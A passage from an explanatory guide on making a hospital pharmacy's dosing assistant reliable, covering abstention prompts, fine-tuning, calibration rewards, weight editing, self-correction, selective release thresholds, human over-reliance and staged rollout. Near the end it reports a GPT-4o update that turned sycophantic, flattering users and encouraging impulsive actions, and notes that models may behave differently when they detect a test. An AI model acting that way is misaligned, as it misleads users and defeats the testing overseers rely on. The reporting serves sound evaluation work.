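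They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were wrong:

| Model | No special instructions | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29%, 22.0% | 56%, 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% | 70%, 32.5% | 71%, 32.2% |
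| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 45%, 51.5% |

Merely permitting "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, and Llama 3 declined nearly every question. I-CALM produced more moderate behaviour, but with it, GPT-5 mini withheld 19% of its right answers as well as 64% of its wrong ones. The researchers measured this by making the model give its best guess on the questions it had declined.

I-CALM had mixed results against simpler methods. Zong and colleagues report that it beat the best alternative by 28.7% on average at separating right answers from wrong ones, but most of that average comes from Llama 3, where the gain was 78%. For GPT-5 mini, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better.

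The models did not use the announced scores to work out when to answer, either. With a score of −100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 99.4% likely to be right. Yet raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers at about 42%, while raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced it to 28.5%. Stating a threshold in the prompt does not ensure that a model follows it, so the pharmacy should try out different numbers on marked questions.

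### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning the assistant on corrected versions of the 100 wrong answers can make it answer wrongly more often if the corrections contain facts it hadn't already learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a Google model each question many times to find out how reliably it knew the answer. They then fine-tuned copies of it on different kinds of fact and tested them on other questions. They either stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, or continued for 50 passes:

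| Facts in the fine-tuning examples | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model always gave the right answer | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Right answer was sometimes its top choice | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right answer appeared only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Model never gave the right answer | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and most of the damage appeared after it had learned them. After 50 passes on unfamiliar facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had always got right before fine-tuning. Stopping training early or removing the unfamiliar examples avoided most of the damage. The best training examples were facts the model already recalled some of the time, perhaps because they gave it practice in retrieving facts it could not yet recall reliably.

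*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later investigated the cause by teaching small models invented facts about invented places. The models began to make mistakes about real places when the invented ones had realistic names, but forgot almost nothing when the names were random strings of characters, even after a million new facts. New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Medicines often have similar names, so teaching an assistant about a new drug could plausibly disturb what it knows about similarly named ones.

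*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on new facts did the most harm when every fact in a category was new. After such training, models gave less attention to the name in the question. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

Kaplan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts reduced accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points. They tested two other remedies. The first, self-distillation, adds a penalty to the loss for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The second was to update only the attention layers. The model then learned the format of the task but almost none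 of the new facts, and kept its old ones. That would suit a pharmacy that wants to teach its assistant to state units and ask for missing weights, but relies on the guide for doses.

Another approach removes unfamiliar claims from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, asked a small model several questions about each claim and deleted the claims it could not recall consistently. They then compared models trained on the original and edited answers by having each write 500 short biographies:

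| | Original answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell by about 78%, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell by half, so the improvement came mainly from the model making fewer claims.

Fine-tuning is a more natural remedy for shortcuts, because the problem is how the model uses the question. If an assistant always answers "500 mg" for a certain medicine, engineers can train it on pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's weight and have different answers. The model can then no longer get a low loss on both questions by using the medicine's name alone. The pneumonia study supports this approach, since the networks did better at the outside hospital when the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates.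 Engineers should test the fine-tuned model on medicines and patient details that were not in the pairs, since it may learn only the corrections it saw.

### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with every answer and changed the reward to

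reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence as a fraction. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p. The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.40 at a stated confidence of 100%, 0.45 at 50% and 0.49 at 70%.

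A model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, because the reward for doing so is zero. When its stated confidence is accurate, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. This would not always hold if the reward used the logarithmic loss instead of the squared gap. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

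Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
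| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, without much loss of accuracy. On other questions it halved the error compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining error was 21 points, which is still far too large for a nurse to rely on the model's confidence. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

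Adding a step at the start of training can also have side effects. In a version for mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra step.

A pharmacy that used this method would need questions like those asked on its wards, with an accurate answer key, because the reward would otherwise train the assistant to state low confidence in correct doses. The assistant would still give about as many wrong answers as before, but it would state low confidence in more of them.

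### Editing one fact in the weights

Retraining a whole model to correct one outdated dose seems wasteful, so fact-editing methods try to change only the few weights that matter for that fact. Many treat certain middle layers as a lookup table, which takes the list of numbers representing a subject and returns another list that influences the answer. They then calculate a small change to a layer's weight matrix so that the medicine's name leads to the new dose.

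An edit to the model's output for one subject also changes its output for other subjects whose lists of numbers overlap with the first subject's list. Suppose medicine A has the list (1, 0), medicine B has (0.6, 0.8) and medicine C has (0, 1). In the simplest kind of edit, each medicine's output changes in proportion to its overlap with A. The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 0.6 for B and 0 for C, so an edit that shifts A's output by 10 shifts B's by 6 and leaves C's unchanged.

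Real editing methods try to limit this spillover but don't eliminate it. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between facts in three older models before editing them. The more two facts overlapped, the more an edit to one tended to change the model's output for the other, even when their subjects were unrelated. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92, but the researchers chose pairs covering a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. Engineers could use such a measurement to choose which other doses to retest after an edit.

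Editing also succeeds less often than early reports suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that edits corrected 38.5% of a model's wrong answers on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. The earlier tests supplied the correct preceding tokens as the model answered and cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so a model could pass even if it would otherwise have started with the wrong word or added a false statement afterwards. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate in realistic tests was about 10%.

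Editing a fact in a model often fails to update the facts that follow from it. *SUIT* (2025) reports that after single edits with three methods, models got only 19–26% of the logically implied facts right. An assistant might correctly repeat that a medicine's new dose is 10 mg per kilogram and still recommend the old 300 mg for a 20 kg child instead of 200 mg. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked best for such implied facts.

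Newer editing methods do less damage to a model's general ability. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two earlier methods cut a model's accuracy on three language tasks to near zero after 100 edits, while its own method kept accuracy close to the original after 500. *EngramEdit* (2026), which changes only a separate memory whose entries the model looks up by short sequences of words, kept over 96% of the original score on six tasks after 5,000 edits.

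Editing a model's weights can make it worse at judging retrieved documents without lowering its general scores, which matters when a hospital also uses retrieval. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a model and measured how strongly it favoured its remembered answers over those in supplied documents. Its score on a broad academic exam did not change. But the strength of this preference varied 36% less across unedited facts, so the model distinguished less between documents it should and should not believe. In a full retrieval test, editing reduced accuracy from 59.2% to 46%. Replacing the page in the guide is therefore a safer way to correct an outdated dose than editing the weights.

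### Asking the model to check itself

An engineer might also tell the assistant to review each answer and correct any mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the leading models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

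The models could not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and asking them to look for problems made them more likely to change both. Since most answers are right, changing even a small share of them to wrong ones can outweigh the corrections. If the pharmacy's assistant corrected 30 of its 100 wrong answers but changed 5% of its 850 right answers to wrong ones, it would have about 12 more errors than before.

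Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right. Huang and colleagues also got gains that way, but a hospital wouldn't have an answer key for the questions it gives the assistant. They also had three copies of a model debate a problem. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

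Later results are better, especially where a model can easily check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction without special training improved answers on tasks such as following explicit constraints and solving word games. Strong models sometimes gained little, and weak ones sometimes could not revise their answers well.

Training can improve a model's ability to check its own answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several systems from 2024 and 2025 and concludes that reinforcement learning made self-correction usable where imitating examples had not, because it gave models feedback on whether the final answer was right. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after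 training on that task, and they needed fewer tokens to solve problems. Without such training, adding the model's own judgments to a majority vote changed the score by between −3.6 and +0.2 points on four tests.

A trained assistant could therefore learn to detect an arithmetic error or a failure to account for the patient's weight. It could not detect an outdated dose per kilogram in the same way, because it would check the figure using the same parameters that store it.

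### Stirring until the test looks right

Engineers rarely find the right correction on the first attempt. They try new instructions, another search program or different training examples, rerun the 1,000 questions after each change, and keep the version with the best score. This process, which resembles the method in Munroe's comic, can raise the score without improving the assistant.

Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error on 1,000 questions is 1.26 percentage points, so some versions will score above 80% by luck and others below. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, above the true accuracy. If the engineers chose the version with the highest score, they would report an accuracy of about 82.4% for a version no better than the other 19.

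| Equally good versions tried | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |

These figures assume that the versions make errors independently. Versions of the same assistant usually fail on many of the same questions, which reduces the excess. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large, about 1.2 points for 20 versions.

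A greater danger is that engineers tailor the corrections to the test. If they read the 100 wrong answers and add an instruction for each medicine involved, the score could rise to 95% without any improvement on other medicines. Once the engineers have used the errors to choose remedies, the original 1,000 questions are no longer a held-out set. They can still use the questions for development, but not to estimate how well the corrected assistant will do on the wards.

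The pharmacy therefore needs a new held-out set, drawn from the same log of nurses' questions, that the engineers don't see until they have chosen a final version. If that version fails and they study its errors, this set also becomes development material, and they need another one to test the next version. If the correction involved fine-tuning, the new set should also include medicines that weren't in the training examples.

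Engineers should record every version they try, including the failures, with its score and what they changed. A top score of 82.4% is weaker evidence of a real improvement after 100 attempts than after two, so nobody can judge it if the log lists only the best-scoring version.

They should also retest the questions that the old version got right. Suppose a correction fixes 40 of the 100 errors and breaks 25 of the 850 right answers. The score rises by 1.5 points, but the assistant now gives nurses the wrong dose on 25 questions it used to answer correctly. Random sampling may explain some of these failures. Rerunning the old version on the same 850 questions shows how many to expect without any change. If it fails on five, the correction probably caused most of the other 20, and a pharmacist should read all 25 before the new version replaces the old one.

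## Deciding which answers to release and which to withhold

Even a corrected assistant will get some doses wrong, so the pharmacy needs a rule for which answers go to the nurse and which questions go to a pharmacist. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters. The machine should pass an input to a person whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors on average while passing on the same number of inputs.

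A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. The pharmacy's original test of 1,000 questions gives these choices:

| Answers released | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of released answers | Score with L = 9 | Score with L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 950 | 95% | 10.5% | −50 | −1,050 |
| Stated confidence of 80% or 98% | 85% | 9.4% | 50 | −750 |
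| Stated confidence of 98% only | 60% | 7.0% | 180 | −240 |
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

With an error penalty (L) of 9, the pharmacy should release only the top group. With a penalty of 19, even that group falls short of the 95% threshold, so the pharmacy should send every question to a pharmacist unless it has evidence about the answers beyond the assistant's confidence.

### Adding an outside check

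Suppose a program compares each dose with the current guide and stops 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The top group of 600 answers then shrinks to about 530 right ones and 8 wrong ones. The error rate falls to about 1.6%, well within the 5% that a penalty of 19 allows, and the score rises from −240 to about 370.

The check also makes more answers worth releasing. In the 80% group, it leaves about 201 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 96% of the remaining answers are right. Releasing these too would raise coverage from 54% to 75% and add about 57 points.

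These results depend on the check catching the errors that the assistant makes with high confidence. Suppose the engineers measured the 80% catch rate on errors they had planted themselves, and the checking program uses the same old guide that the assistant learned from. If it catches only 8 of the 42 confident errors, 34 remain among 564 released answers, so the error rate is 6% and the score is below zero again. If it catches none, the error rate is 7.3%, slightly worse than without the check, because the program still stops 28 right answers.

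Models often share errors, so a second AI model can fail in the same way. The pharmacy should therefore measure the check's detection rate on the assistant's own confident errors. Even if the check catches 34 of those 42, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 67% to 90%.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on one set of questions may have worked by luck. Conformal methods set aside a collection of marked questions, called a calibration set, and use it to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on future errors.

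Suppose the pharmacy wants nurses to receive wrong answers to at most 5% of questions. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong answers released in the calibration set, adds one, and divides by the number of questions plus one. With the 1,000 test questions as the calibration set, releasing everything gives 101/1,001, or 10.1%. A threshold of 80% gives 8.1% and a threshold of 98% gives 4.3%, so the pharmacy chooses 98%.

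This works because the next nurse's question can be treated as one more in the pile, making 1,001. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, so that any of the 1,001 could equally well have come last (an assumption statisticians call exchangeability), the chance that it leads to a released error equals the share of released errors in the whole pile. The pharmacy doesn't yet know whether the new answer is wrong, so it adds one error to the count to be safe. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never releases more errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the same argument to control errors in the separate claims of a model's answer.

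The guarantee is an average over all questions, including the withheld ones. At the 98% threshold, the system releases wrong answers to 4.2% of the test questions, but 7% of the answers that nurses read are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on abstention limits the first figure, the joint chance of answering and being wrong.

Other methods limit the error rate among released answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one called COIN, which sets the threshold using an upper confidence bound on that rate. With the outside check, the pharmacy releases about 8 wrong answers in 538, and the 95% upper bound is about 2.7%. That would satisfy a 3% limit but not a 2% limit. If the pharmacy tries many thresholds, it also has to allow for the chance that one passes by luck.

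A guarantee on the average error rate can hide a much higher rate among children, just as the pharmacy's overall score can. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) controls the risk within groups, which requires marked questions from each group.

Distribution shift voids the guarantee. If a children's hospital starts using an assistant calibrated on adult wards, its questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and the calculation does not detect the change. The same applies after engineers retrain the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out questions but claims no conformal guarantee, citing these problems.

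*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) summarises several applications to language models. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues had a model abstain when its repeated answers disagreed too much, with a guaranteed limit on the hallucination rate. Mohri and Hashimoto removed doubtful claims from an answer until the rest was factual with a guaranteed probability. In the earlier answer about a child's pain relief, their method might keep "300 mg" and remove the claim that the dose can be doubled.

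The same paper cites Kotte's result that if a share μ of a model's answers is wrong and the limit is α, a method that makes no assumptions about the data must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers. For the pharmacy, with 10.5% wrong and a limit of 5%, this is 5.8%, or about 55 answers. Only a perfect detector, which never withholds a right answer, could meet the limit by withholding so few. The 98% threshold withholds 37% of the answers and still leaves 7% of the released ones wrong.

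### Training the model or training a selector

Engineers can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and train a separate program, called a selector, to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and two sets of factual questions. They set thresholds of 65% and 85%, with matching penalties for errors.

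The simplest selector asked the model whether its own answer was true and converted the result into a calibrated probability using 500 marked answers. The trained selector was a version of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 marked answers to predict which were right. The table gives results over both thresholds, with the best-scoring of four reinforcement-learning methods:

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
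|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the trained selector released more answers than calibrated confidence did, and fewer of them were wrong. Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across repeated runs. One difficulty is that the training compared several responses to the same question and rewarded the better ones. If none of the responses abstained, a higher threshold lowered every reward equally, so the model gained no extra reason to abstain.

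NQ-Open tested the selectors under distribution shift, because they had been calibrated only on TriviaQA. At the 85% threshold, at most 15% of released answers should be wrong. The trained selector's error rate was 11.3% on TriviaQA but 33.8% on NQ-Open, and every method scored worse on NQ-Open than a program that always abstains. Strict marking explains part of this failure. In a sample of 150 responses from both sets, a reviewer found 40 correct answers that the marking program had rejected. After those corrections, the trained selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to zero to show whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

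### How often people accept wrong advice

A hospital might expect its staff to catch the remaining errors. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, the pharmacists still rejected it 76.7% of the time if they saw only the AI's advice, and 83.3% if they also saw how uncertain it was. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so these rates represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. Without AI, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles.

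People did much worse in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they rejected only 35–44% of wrong AI advice. Richer interfaces made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Expertise helps but does not always stop people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when they saw a wrong suggestion they believed came from an AI.

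Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by trusting it too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), wrong advice misled quiz teams in only 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, but the rate rose to over 10% when AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

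The difficulty of checking may explain some of this variation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. The pharmacy can make checking easier by showing the relevant page of the dosing guide next to the dose.

When the assistant withholds an answer, the pharmacist who takes over should not see the dose it would have given. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, people who saw its outputs adopted its answer more than half the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends that the person and the AI judge each case independently before a program combines their judgments. In the pharmacy, the program could then compare the two doses and send disagreements to a second pharmacist.

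Reviewers also need to feel free to say they don't know. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated that response, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people rely on the AI less and override it more often.

Withholding some answers can change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people financial advice from an AI that either always answered or sometimes abstained at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less. The advice was equally good in both cases, so greater acceptance doesn't show that a system has become more reliable. The pharmacy can measure how vigilant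 its staff are by including known wrong doses in a practice session with no real patients.

### Invented citations in court

Many lawyers have cited AI-invented cases in court filings, even though they have a professional duty to check their citations and whether a case exists is among the easiest claims to verify. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT. When the court questioned them, they supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

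In a more recent case, a lawyer did review a brief, but used AI for all three rounds and did not personally check the citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost. Courts have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent decision and fictitious people after a law clerk used AI. In October an appeals court took the case away from that judge.

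Charlotin maintains the main tracker of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where the use of AI was only alleged. The count was 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The latest figures will probably rise, because some cases evidently reach the tracker late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of about 712 last December, and the tracker has since added over 1,600 cases, more than the 1,390 logged for 2026.

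The tracker can't show how often lawyers' checks fail, because it includes people who represented themselves, leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and doesn't count filings in which AI caused no problem.

### Releasing in stages

The pharmacy should set its limits before the final test, because people who have already seen a result may be tempted to choose a limit that it meets. Suppose a new held-out set gives the same results as before for the top group with the outside check, and the pharmacy also tests 3,000 questions about high-risk medicines:

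| Limit set in advance | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on wrong answers among those released: 5% | 2.7% | Pass |
| Coverage of at least 50% | 54% | Pass |
| No potentially fatal dose in 3,000 high-risk questions | One | Fail |

The assistant is not ready for general release, but the pharmacy could block all questions about high-risk medicines and consider a trial for the rest. It would first have to confirm that the block works and that coverage is still at least 50%.

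The trial can begin with the assistant answering real questions in the background while nurses see only the pharmacists' answers. The next stage might give 5% of nurses access to the assistant. If the hospital has 100,000 questions a year, these nurses ask about 96 a week and receive about 52 answers from the assistant. At an error rate of 1.6%, roughly one answer a week is wrong. A pharmacist should check all 52, since nurses can report only the errors they notice.

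At about 50 answers a week, a month of this testing would reveal an error rate of 10%, or about five wrong answers a week. It would probably miss an overdose that occurs once in 2,000 answers, because one would appear on average only every nine months. Models that detect a test may also behave differently in use, so checks on real answers must continue after release.

A small trial can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a pharmacy, an assistant with the same tendency could agree with a nurse who suggests a wrong dose.

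The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

That response was a poor check on this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's user trials rely on similar ratings. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

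OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

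The pharmacy must be able to withdraw its assistant much faster than that. It should keep the previous version ready, or have a way to send every question to a pharmacist, and practise the switch before the trial. It should also decide in advance what triggers a withdrawal, such as a single potentially fatal dose or more than five wrong answers in a week, and name a pharmacist on each shift who can order it without waiting for a meeting. Withdrawing the assistant doesn't correct the doses it has already recommended, so the pharmacy must record every answer and who received it so it can warn those nurses and check on their patients.
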